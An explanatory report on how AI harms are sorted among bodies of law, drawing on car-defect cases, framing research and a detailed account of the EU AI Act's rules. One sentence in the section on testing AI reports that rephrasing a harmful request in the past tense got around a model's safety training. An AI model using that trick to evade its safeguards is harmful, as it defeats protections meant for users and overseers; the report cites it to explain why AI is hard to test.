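# Which Body of Law Governs AI Risk, and Why the Choice Matters

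## What a body of law decides once it claims a harm

A body of law is a settled field with its own purpose, tests, institutions and remedies. Six matter most for AI: product safety, human rights, product liability, consumer protection, critical infrastructure, and arms and export control. They differ in who must act, who may complain and what a successful complaint achieves. Most of the harms an AI system can cause could fall under several of these fields at once. A chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice may be an unsafe product, a falsely advertised service or grounds for damages, depending on who brings the matter and before which authority.

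### One kind of brake failure, three proceedings

In October 1958 Chester Vandermark bought a new Ford from a California dealer. About six weeks later, on the San Bernardino Freeway, the car pulled to the right, would not steer back, and hit a light post. Vandermark and his sister suffered serious injuries and sued the dealer and Ford. Their expert testified that a piston in the brake system had failed to retract far enough, so that trapped fluid heated, expanded and applied the brakes by itself. Dirt, a wrong-sized part or bad assembly could have caused this, but the collision had damaged the car too badly for anyone to find out which. The trial judge struck out the expert's list of possible causes.

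In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the California Supreme Court revived the claims on appeal. The plaintiffs could prove the defect by circumstantial evidence and did not have to prove that anyone had been careless. Under this rule, called strict liability, the seller of a defective product is liable for the injury even if it took care. The rule covered the dealer as well as Ford, even though the dealer's contract promised only to replace bad parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles.

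Unlike that suit, which concerned what had happened to two people in one car, a safety recall covers the whole model line. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, can order a recall under a 1966 statute when a defect poses an unreasonable risk and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. According to NHTSA's booklet for car owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, the agency needs no fixed number of complaints to investigate, and manufacturers initiate most recalls.

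In June 2025 Volvo recalled 11,469 hybrid and electric cars that could lose all braking after coasting downhill for 100 seconds or more in certain driving modes. NHTSA knew of one serious incident. A software update issued to fix rear-view cameras under an earlier recall had introduced the fault, and Volvo fixed it with another update. Under a recall the manufacturer must repair the car, replace it or refund the price. A recall does not compensate anyone hurt before the repair, who must sue separately, as the statute expressly allows.

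The third proceeding concerned advertising. In January 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, announced settlements with General Motors and two large dealer groups. They had advertised used cars as rigorously inspected (General Motors cited a 172-point inspection) without disclosing that some had unrepaired recalls, including for defects that could affect braking. The FTC (2016) did not have to show that any brake had failed. Its proposed 20-year orders barred such inspection claims unless the car was free of open recalls or the advertisement clearly disclosed them. They also required the companies to write to recent buyers. A dealer could comply and still sell unrepaired cars, as long as its advertising was honest.

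### Eight questions

The three proceedings come apart at eight points, and the same eight questions serve for any body of law.

| Question | Damages suit | Safety recall | False-advertising action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What interest does the law protect? | The injured person's health and property | The safety of everyone on the road | The buyer's ability to choose on true information |
| What event triggers it? | An injury that a defect caused | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk across a group of vehicles | A claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable buyer on a point that matters |
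| Who is the duty-holder? | Manufacturer and dealer | Manufacturer | Advertiser, sometimes also its agency |
| What conduct does it require? | Selling cars free of dangerous defects | Reporting the defect, telling owners, fixing it free | Truthful claims, with evidence in hand beforehand |
| Who must prove what? | The injured person: defect, injury and the link between them | The regulator, if the manufacturer goes to court: a defect that bears on safety | The agency: that the advertisement is likely to mislead |
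| Who enforces? | The injured person, in court | NHTSA | The FTC, state authorities, sometimes competitors |
| What remedy follows? | Money | Repair, replacement or refund | Orders, notices to buyers, refunds, penalties |
| Before or after harm? | After | After sale, ideally before injury | After the advertisement runs, with or without injury |

The duty-holder is the person, company or state on which a rule places the obligation, and one accident can involve several. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the example of a car crash, where the victim typically has one claim against the owner, another against the driver if the driver was at fault, and a third against the producer if the car had a defect.

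Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. Vandermark's sister had standing even though she had not bought the car. A company that loses sales to a rival's false advertisement has standing under the Lanham Act, a federal statute. The company can also complain to the FTC, but the agency acts only where it sees a public interest and does not step into a dispute between two firms. A remedy is what a successful claimant or enforcer obtains.

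The last question separates before-the-fact rules, such as licences and tests, from after-the-fact rules, such as damages and penalties, which apply once harm has occurred. Federal brake standards are clearly before-the-fact and Vandermark's suit is clearly after-the-fact, but a recall can be both, since it often follows a first accident and is meant to prevent a second.

The Institute for Law & AI's primer *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) instead classifies AI legislation by the harm it addresses, the design of the intervention and the actor it targets. That suits a legislator drafting new rules from scratch. It is less useful for working out whether a victim can sue, because a single category of harm, such as psychological harm, can fall under several bodies of law with different answers.

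### Regulation, tort, public enforcement and treaties

Law governs conduct in several ways. Regulation, in the general sense, means rules that a legislature or agency sets in advance for everyone in a certain position, such as all car makers. Tort law lets victims sue whoever injured them for compensation. In public enforcement, an authority acts against a rule-breaker on the public's behalf, as the FTC did with General Motors, and the people affected may receive only a letter. A treaty is an agreement that binds the states that join it, and it usually affects companies only through the national laws that carry it out.

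In the European Union, "regulation" also has a narrower meaning. According to the European Commission's *Types of EU law*, an EU regulation applies directly and uniformly in every member state. An EU directive sets a binding result, and each state writes its own law to achieve it, generally within two years. The EU AI Act is a regulation, so companies can read their duties in the Act itself. The EU's new product liability rules are a directive, so a claimant will rely on the national law that implements them. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, these rules entered into force in December 2024 but cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The EU can pass either kind of law only where its member states have given it the power to do so in the EU treaties.

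### The six bodies of law

Human rights law protects people's dignity, equality, privacy and freedom, mainly against the state. Its modern form grew out of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the treaties that followed. Individuals enforce it in national courts and, in Europe, before the European Court of Human Rights. Consumer protection law protects buyers from misleading and unfair business conduct. In the United States it rests on state statutes and the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which Congress widened in 1938 to cover deception of consumers. The FTC and state attorneys general usually enforce these laws.

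Critical infrastructure regulation aims to keep essential services such as electricity, water and hospitals running. It developed from the older supervision of utilities and from governments' growing concern since the 1990s about sabotage and cyberattack. Sector regulators and cybersecurity agencies enforce it against the operators. Arms control limits weapons by agreement between states, and export control keeps sensitive technology from reaching rivals or weapons programmes. Both took much of their present form during the Cold War. Governments enforce export control through licences, while for arms control they rely on verification, which means checking that other states are keeping an agreement.

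Product safety law keeps dangerous goods off the market. The EU's version goes back to the "New Approach" of 1985, a set of common safety rules that let goods move freely between member states, and national market surveillance authorities enforce it. Product liability law compensates people injured by defective products, who enforce it themselves by suing. American courts developed the strict form in the early 1960s, and the EU adopted its own by directive in 1985.

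### Why product safety and product liability are separate

Product safety law and product liability law have different functions, although both use the terms "product", "defect" and "producer", and the EU created its two regimes in the same year. Safety law consists of duties that a producer owes before sale and that an authority checks, while liability law gives a person a claim after an injury. The European Commission's *Application of the Council Directive on the approximation of the laws* (2018), a review of the liability rules, calls liability the "safety net" for accidents that happen despite the safety rules.

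Safety law and liability law also apply different tests. A producer satisfies safety law by meeting stated requirements, and for many goods it must attach the CE mark before sale to confirm this. Under the 1985 liability rules, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The Commission's review describes a rider whose front brakes seized without warning on a well-maintained, two-year-old motorbike. The rider won without identifying any fault in design or manufacture, because other bikes of the type did not behave that way and the court could infer that the brakes were defective.

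A product can pass its safety checks and still be defective, and an illegal product gives nobody a damages claim if it hasn't hurt anyone. But safety rules do affect product liability. The European Commission noted in 2020 that a product that breaks mandatory safety rules counts as defective, and under the 1985 Product Liability Directive a producer is not liable if the defect came from obeying a public authority's rules.

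*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1984), gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. A regulator often knows less than the firm about a particular danger, which favours liability. But the threat of a suit deters too little if the firm would go bankrupt before paying or if no victim comes forward. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) models these considerations formally and concludes that using the two together is generally better than relying on either alone.

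European figures suggest that the worry about missing lawsuits is justified. A study for the European Commission found only 798 product liability claims across the EU between 2000 and 2016. The true number was probably higher, since many disputes settle privately and the databases were incomplete, but 798 is still low for a market of that size. Consumer groups attributed the low number to the difficulty of proving that the defect caused the damage.

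### Why AI strains the sorting

The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan observes that foundation models, the large and adaptable models behind most current AI products, can serve as speakers, tools and agents in commercial, social, military and political life. The same model might rank job applicants, advise patients and write control software for a power company, and the interest at stake depends on the use. For example, if the ranking is discriminatory, the rejected applicant must look beyond the new liability rules, which do not compensate violations of fundamental rights, according to an explainer from EUbusiness, a news service on EU affairs, that uses the same example.

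Control over an AI system is also spread across many parties. Ford made a similar argument in 1964, pointing out that the car had passed through two other dealers and that the selling dealer had removed the power steering unit. The California Supreme Court answered that the maker of the completed product stays responsible whatever work it delegates, and that maker and dealer could settle the cost between themselves. With AI, it is harder to say who makes the completed product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists model developers, application builders, deployers and users as sharing responsibility, and describes how well existing liability law fits as uncertain. The difference may be one of degree, since cars and computers have long supply chains too, but a car maker does not usually sell through thousands of firms that each turn the car into a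 different product.

An AI model's behaviour is also hard to explain and test. Vandermark's expert could not say which fault had stopped the piston, but he could list a few possible faults. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a model's input led to its output, and that developers cannot offer the measurable guarantees that older safety-critical industries provide. In one experiment, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. These problems weaken rules that apply before harm occurs, because a test may miss the failure that matters, and rules that apply afterwards, because the victim has to explain what went wrong. The European Commission warned in 2020 that the victim may need the opposing company's cooperation to see the algorithm or the data.

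Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) had already identified foreseeability, causation and control as problems for the law. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) makes much the same criticism of legal frameworks that assume stable technology, traceable causes and an identifiable human agent.

Some of the harms that people fear most from AI have not happened. A damages suit needs an injured plaintiff, so before-the-fact rules are the natural choice for these harms. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, by the law professor Margot Kaminski, grants that regulating risk in advance seems to suit harms that are widespread, hard to trace and possibly still to come. But Kaminski objects that this approach carries "policy baggage", because regulators who use it tend to accept that the technology will be used and try to improve it instead of asking whether to use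 it at all. The objection is stronger against impact assessments, its main target, than against before-the-fact rules that ban a use outright.

NHTSA uses complaint files, crash data and warranty claims to decide on recalls. A legislator considering a harm that has not yet occurred has none of this evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may prove useless or even harmful, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

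## How an AI harm is assigned to a body of law

Classifying a harm means deciding which body of law it belongs to. Legislators, agencies, litigants and courts all do this, and few of them start from a neutral study of the harm. Legislators can use only the powers they hold, agencies tend to notice what they can already act on, claimants want a particular remedy, and judges look for the nearest case they know.

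### Legislative power

Most of the EU's treaty powers each cover a single field, such as environmental protection. No treaty article lets the EU legislate generally to protect fundamental rights. A general EU law on AI therefore needed another basis, and the broadest one available was Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows measures for the "establishment and functioning of the internal market".

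The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, published in April 2021, noted that some member states were already considering their own rules to make AI safe and respectful of rights. It argued that different national rules would split the market and leave companies and users unsure which applied, and that common EU rules were the best solution because AI products cross borders easily. In this argument, rights matter legally because national laws protecting them might obstruct trade.

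The final text, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), keeps this structure. The purpose stated in its first recital (one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles) is to improve the internal market while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law. A second treaty provision, Article 16 on personal data, is the legal basis only for the restrictions on certain police uses: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and risk assessments of individuals. The European Union cited only Article 114 when it amended the Act in 2026.

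The EU's power to regulate its market suits rules about things that people sell. The EU also already had a product safety system, and it wrote the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to fit it. As a result, those rules mostly treat a threat to someone's rights as a defect that the provider must prevent before sale.

The treaties ruled out a free-standing rights law, but Article 114 did not require legislators to choose product safety from the options that remained. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competing European Values Under the Spotlight of the AI Act* (2024) points out that the EU also used Article 114 for the European Media Freedom Act, which is mainly about democracy. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) goes further and argues that Article 114 now serves to build a regulated market with public-interest aims written into it.

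The legal basis also limits member states. Because the AI Act exists to secure free movement, a state may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. National laws with other legitimate aims, such as labour laws or laws protecting minors, can still limit the use of some systems. A government that wants stricter rules on software for managing workers therefore has good reason to write them as labour law.

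American state legislatures do not have to trace each law to a specific grant of power, and their AI bills vary much more. In 2025 they introduced over 1,200 AI bills, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. The Institute for Law & AI complains that the media calls all of these "AI legislation", although they cover subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making and rogue AI.

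### Institutional mandate

Agencies describe a problem in terms of the powers they already have. The FTC and NHTSA both had the facts right about General Motors's unrepaired cars, but the FTC treated them as an advertising matter because it had power over advertising, while NHTSA was responsible for the repairs themselves.

Parliamentary committees also have mandates. A European Parliament briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, lists the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection alone as provisionally responsible for the AI proposal. The Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023) shows that by May 2023 the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs shared responsibility. The civil liberties members could amend the text, but it was already written as a product law, and making it another kind of law would have meant starting again.

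This is an example of institutional path dependence, in which earlier choices make similar choices easier later, even where a different one might fit better. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, finds the pattern in both the US and the EU. The US standards agency NIST based its AI risk framework on its cybersecurity framework. A Washington State bill drew on environmental review, and the EU borrowed from product regulation. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if legislators ignore the structural differences between the two.

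Path dependence reflects practical advantages as well as inertia. No one can predict what a new agency will do until it has the staff, procedures and court rulings that an existing agency already has. But part of the harm may fall outside every existing mandate, in which case no institution will describe it.

### Pleading

Claimants usually choose the body of law that offers the remedy they want. Chester Vandermark sued over a defect because he wanted compensation, and a recall would have got him a repaired car instead. American procedure lets a plaintiff plead several claims in the alternative, even inconsistent ones, so the first classification need not be final.

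The claim then affects how the plaintiff describes the technology. In class actions against the companies behind the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, the plaintiffs alleged copyright infringement. Because copyright law concerns copying, they needed to point to copies, so they called the models "sophisticated collage tools" that store the training images in compressed form. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and work more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. On that description, training falls outside copyright or counts as fair use, which needs no permission. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas reports both descriptions in LawAI's literature review *AI is Like…* and calls such disputes "battles of analogies".

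Defendants also choose their words carefully. Social media platforms have resisted being called "media companies" and prefer "technology companies", because the label can determine which rules apply to them. Similar incentives drive the disputes over whether a chatbot is a product.

A plaintiff can assign a harm to a body of law through pleading only if they have standing to sue over it. If a system slightly worsens the information that millions of people receive, there may be no claimant with a large enough loss, which leaves the matter to legislators and agencies.

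### Judicial analogy

Judges faced with a new technology tend to extend the nearest category they know. According to Maas, they do this because familiar cases come to mind most easily and stretching an old rule takes less effort than making a new one. An analogy also lets them settle a case without reopening the argument about what the law is for. This tendency is even stronger in international law, since amending a treaty can take many years.

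In the mid-2000s, American courts dealing with claims of censorship by search engines compared the engines to newspaper editorials. Chatbots raise a similar choice of comparison. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may have some of that protection if the chatbot resembles a search engine, but may be liable for its false statements if it creates its own content. In 2023, the US Supreme Court decided two cases that could have settled how Section 230 applies to algorithmic recommendations, *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, but it did not reach the question in either.

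International lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war. Each comparison leads to different conclusions about whether the weapon is lawful. The facts about the weapon do not settle which comparison is right, because the weapon resembles all four in some respect.

### Metaphors at five stages

According to Maas, metaphors can affect a technology long before it reaches a court. He distinguishes five stages, beginning with innovation. After General Motors cancelled its EV1 electric car, the phrase "computer on wheels" arguably helped keep engineers and investors interested in electric vehicles. The second stage is research into a technology's effects, where the likeness between software code and legal text led legal scholars to study code.

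At the third stage, a metaphor helps to put a problem on the political agenda or keep it off. Vivid descriptions of injuries helped the campaigns against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines but have worked less well against "killer robots". The fourth stage is policymaking, where early debates about nanotechnology drew on comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms. Calling AI a "product" at this stage makes product safety law look like the obvious tool, and it draws attention away from dangers that arise during development and from effects on rights that do not look like consumer harms. At the last stage, metaphors influence how legislators word a statute and how courts read it.

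Maas's example of an institutional effect is "cyberwar". For over a decade, the US military described the internet and related systems as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this framing expanded the military's role in cybersecurity, supported the creation of US Cyber Command and affected how international law applies to cyber operations. An attack on a power company's computers could also be treated as a crime for the police or a reliability problem for the utility regulator. The example is weaker as proof that words cause outcomes, because the military both used the framing and gained from it.

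### Harms as "risks"

Kaminski argues that when lawmakers treat the harms of AI as risks, they bring in the tools and known problems of risk regulation in other fields. This "policy baggage" includes the tendency to fix a technology and then deploy it, which the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin calls "techno-correctionist".

Risk regulation also works badly for harms that are hard to quantify. A regulator can set a permitted level for a toxic chemical more easily than it can tell a developer to make a system fair. The draft AI Act required developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand, and Kaminski asks how anyone could do that for an injury to dignity. Regulators may entirely ignore harms they cannot quantify. Kaminski cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which declined to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the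 risk.

Even a number may conceal a policy choice. When American food regulators had to decide what animal studies of carcinogens meant for people, they settled on a conversion factor of one hundred, based more on intuition and caution than on measurement. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls presenting policy choices as science the "science charade", and outsiders find it hard to challenge because they cannot tell where the science stops. Kaminski sees the same danger in the EU's decision to leave much of the AI Act's technical content to private standards bodies.

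Finally, risk regulation often provides no compensation to the people it fails to protect. It may even prevent them from suing. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices displaced injured patients' claims under state law. Without lawsuits, regulators also lose a source of information about what went wrong.

The lack of compensation is a design choice, however. The AI Act preserves existing rights to compensation for defective products, so the two systems complement each other in the EU. Courts, too, have trouble putting a value on dignity, though they at least give the injured person a hearing. Kaminski's point about hidden policy choices is harder to answer, because a legislature that could agree on what "fair" means would have less need to delegate the question.

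Choosing risk regulation still leaves open which kind. Kaminski describes four models, which can conflict with one another.

| Model | Origin | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment | US agencies, 1960s to 1980s | Regulators measure a harm and usually weigh costs against benefits |
| Democratic oversight | The US National Environmental Policy Act | The public sees an assessment before a project starts and can debate it |
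| Allocation of resources by risk | The UK's Hampton Report of 2005 | Regulators score firms or activities and concentrate on the riskiest |
| Enterprise risk management | Companies' internal practice | Firms find and reduce their own risks continuously, sometimes with official guidance |

The AI Act descends from the British model of allocating resources by risk, and NIST's framework from enterprise risk management. The difference matters most for impact assessments. Many AI laws use that name, but the assessment may be a public document, evidence for a regulator or an internal company file. A company that must publish its findings may look for problems less frankly, so a law meant to serve the public and improve internal management at once may do neither well. Critics who expect public debate often find that the law provides only for the internal file.

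### Does the wording change what people decide?

Maas and Kaminski both assume that how people describe a harm affects what they do about it. In *Metaphors We Think With*, the best-known test of that assumption, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures in both versions. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the "beast" group proposed enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56% of the "virus" group. The rest favoured social reform, such as better schools. Only 15 students named the metaphor as an influence, and most pointed to the statistics.

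In a second experiment, 253 American adults read one of two versions that differed by a single word. Of those who read "beast", 71% chose enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". The effect disappeared when participants instead gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a text without the metaphor. When participants had to pick an issue to investigate, 40% of the "beast" group chose policing or prisons, compared with 22% of the "virus" group, but the difference disappeared if the metaphor came in the last sentence. The psychologists inferred that a metaphor works by organising the information that follows it. Their 2013 paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported an effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

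The result has not always been replicated. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) objected that the original study had no neutral version and did not measure people's prior opinions. The one-word text also contained other phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", that could support either metaphor. They ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and added a version that called crime a "problem". They also tested texts without the supporting phrases, and in two experiments they asked for opinions before and after reading. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the text used. The first three experiments were too small to rule out a weak effect, so they designed the fourth to detect one, and again found none.

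Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies, so researchers needed new measures of which policies people associate with each metaphor. They again found an effect with updated materials. Together, the experiments suggest that a metaphor can sometimes sway people who know little about a problem, but that the effect depends heavily on the materials. Even in the original study, most of the "virus" group chose enforcement. Unlike legislators, the participants did not have to consider budgets, legal mandates or lobbyists.

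### Interests and power

The rival explanation is that interests and power decide the outcome, and people then choose a description to fit it. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, treats declarations of an "arms race" as political tools that people usually use to press for more spending, criticise those in office or call for measures against a perceived danger. On this view, a ministry finds the arms-race metaphor convincing because it wants a larger defence budget. The platforms that object to the label "media company" and the plaintiffs who speak of collage tools fit the same pattern.

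A metaphor can also illustrate a policy that is defended on other grounds. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI and prefer regulation that makes firms manage their own risks. The leash illustrates that policy but is unlikely to persuade a reader who rejects the policy.

Interests explain the choice of words better than the experiments do, but not completely. The limits on EU power existed long before anyone proposed an AI law, and they constrained supporters and opponents of strict rules alike. Also, once a term is in a statute or treaty, courts often give it its ordinary meaning, whatever the drafters or experts had in mind. The wording may then no longer serve its original purpose. American export controls of the 1990s defined "high-performance computers" by thresholds that did not allow for how fast the technology was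 changing. The Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but the Soviet Union later developed a system that could carry them through space without technically putting them "in orbit".

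## Product safety rules: the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats risky AI systems much as EU law treats lifts, toys and medical devices. It builds on the New Legislative Framework, the current version of the EU's 1985 New Approach to product safety. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the largest group of them.

How strictly the Act regulates an AI system depends mainly on the system's use. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems must meet the full product requirements. For chatbots and deepfake generators, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act leaves most other software to voluntary codes, and it does not cover systems for purely military use. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules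 because they did not fit the product-safety approach.

### A recruitment tool before sale

Suppose a software company wants to sell a supermarket chain a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. The program is high-risk because of the purpose for which the provider sells it, and the same code would carry none of the high-risk duties if the company sold it for sorting recipes. An annex to the Act lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, gives CV-sorting software as its example for employment.

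The provider may argue that its tool is not high-risk. The Act exempts systems that play only a small part in a human decision, for example by performing a narrow procedural task. A program that puts CVs into a uniform layout might qualify. One that ranks applicants almost certainly would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. The provider makes this judgement itself, without prior review, but must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, call this the clearest example of the Act's light touch. They also think the exemption gives companies an incentive to add a human reviewer, sincerely or for show, to escape the rules. A proposal to abolish the registration duty failed, though the EU did shorten the form.

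If the tool is high-risk, the provider must run a risk management system. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, reduce them and test the result. One foreseeable risk is that the program ranks women below equally qualified men. The provider must reduce that risk to an acceptable level but does not have to eliminate it. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes this as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

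The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. They must also suit the people the deployer will use the tool on. If the provider trained the tool on job applications to British banks, it would need to establish that the data also suit people applying for shelf-stacking jobs in Spain. To look for bias, the provider may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health, which data protection law normally shields. The Act lets the provider use this information if no other data would do, but the provider must delete it after correcting the bias.

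The provider also has to write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In its instructions, it must explain to the supermarket how accurate the tool is, how it performs for particular groups and what human oversight it needs. The supermarket has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the tool, keep the logs for at least six months in most cases, and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

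The division of work is awkward for oversight. The provider decides how closely recruiters should check the rankings, although it may never have seen the supermarket's hiring department. The supermarket mainly has to follow the manual. Kaminski and Selbst cite the criticism that this leaves nobody responsible for the software and its human users as a whole.

The next step is the conformity assessment, in which the provider shows before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. It covers the technical documentation, the plan for monitoring the product after sale and the company's quality management system. The Act lists thirteen elements for that system, including design control, data management and a statement of which managers are responsible for what.

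The provider of the recruitment tool carries out this assessment itself, and no outside review is required. A biometric system needs an outside assessor unless its provider has followed official standards. AI inside a medical device or another regulated product goes through the procedure in that product's own law, which often involves an outside body. The EU's data protection authorities asked for outside assessment and did not get it. According to Kaminski and Selbst, European scholars and activists cite self-assessment as evidence that the Act does not take fundamental rights seriously enough.

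When the assessment is complete, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool in a public EU database. It can then sell the tool in all 27 member states.

### After the sale

The provider must keep collecting information on how the tool performs. Suppose the supermarket's recruiters notice after a year that the tool almost never shortlists anyone over fifty. If this amounts to a risk to fundamental rights, the supermarket must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on the EU market. The provider must investigate and correct, disable, withdraw or recall the tool as necessary.

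The authority can demand the technical documentation and the training data, and it can bring in the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to fix the tool or take it off the market. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban or recall the tool. Rejected applicants can complain to the authority, but the Act gives them no right to sue the provider.

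Member states have chosen very different authorities to enforce the Act. According to law professors Kaminski and Selbst, Finland chose existing product regulators, with its transport and communications agency as the contact point, while Italy chose its cybersecurity agency. Luxembourg and Malta involved their data protection authorities, and Poland and Romania planned new bodies. Kaminski and Selbst expect enforcement to vary as a result, since an inspector who knows electrical goods may know little about discrimination law.

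The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, made the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, solely responsible for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. If a large AI developer sold a recruitment tool that ran on its own model, a national authority that suspected a breach could only ask the AI Office to act, and the Office would have to say within four months whether it would. The Office can inspect premises, order access to the system and charge uncooperative companies up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

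The Act sets these maximum fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|
| Selling or using a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking the duties of a provider or deployer | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

A provider with a turnover of €2 billion that ignored the data requirements could therefore pay up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. In 2026 the EU extended this concession to slightly larger firms, except for banned practices.

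### Who decides what "appropriate" means

The Act requires the recruitment tool to be appropriately accurate but does not set a level. It leaves most such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. In May 2023 the Commission gave the task to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that also write standards for ordinary industrial goods. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. A company may choose not to follow one, but it must then show for itself that its product complies. Most companies want certainty, so Kaminski and Selbst expect the standards to become the law in practice.

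This is why they call the Act a "legal exoskeleton". It is hard on the outside, as a directly binding regulation with large fines, but soft on the inside, because others have yet to decide much of what a provider must do. Standards might set exact metrics or repeat the Act's vague wording at greater length. In the second case, a company could satisfy every formal requirement and still sell a poor product.

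Kaminski and Selbst also object to who decides the details the Act leaves open. They find it odd that product inspectors should oversee fundamental rights, and "downright bizarre" that private standards bodies should make decisions about them. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, similarly proposes that EU law forbid using standards to define fundamental rights or ethical values.

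Another concern is foreign influence. The EU was early to pass an AI law but not to develop standards. In the United States, NIST published its AI risk framework in 2023, and China has grown more active in international standards bodies. World trade rules also push the EU to build on international standards where they exist. Kaminski and Selbst conclude that the EU is as likely to import American and Chinese values through its standards as to export its own. The Commission seems to share some of this concern, since it reportedly excluded a third European body, ETSI, from the work because of non-European influence in it.

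The standards process has public safeguards. The Commission can reject an inadequate standard and write its own "common specifications". In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public must have access to the ones at issue in the case. But the Commission has a weaker record on rights than the Court, which has twice struck down data-transfer arrangements that the Commission negotiated with the United States.

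For the recruitment tool, a committee of engineers could usefully decide how to measure and report error rates for different groups. But equality law, not the committee's technical judgment, determines how large a gap between men's and women's chances of an interview is lawful, even if the standard specifies a number.

### General-purpose models

Every step so far started from an intended use. A large language model has no single intended use for which its developer could list the risks or test the model. The Commission wrote its 2021 proposal for systems that one company builds and another uses for a particular purpose. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the legislators were still negotiating. They added a separate set of rules for general-purpose models instead of redrafting the whole law.

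The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. The model becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on their models the information those companies need. They must also adopt a copyright policy, respect opt-outs from training by rights holders, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties but not the copyright duties.

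Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. This category covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as the number of its users. Developers in this tier must evaluate the model, test it by simulating attacks and misuse, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. The Act does not exempt open-source models in this tier.

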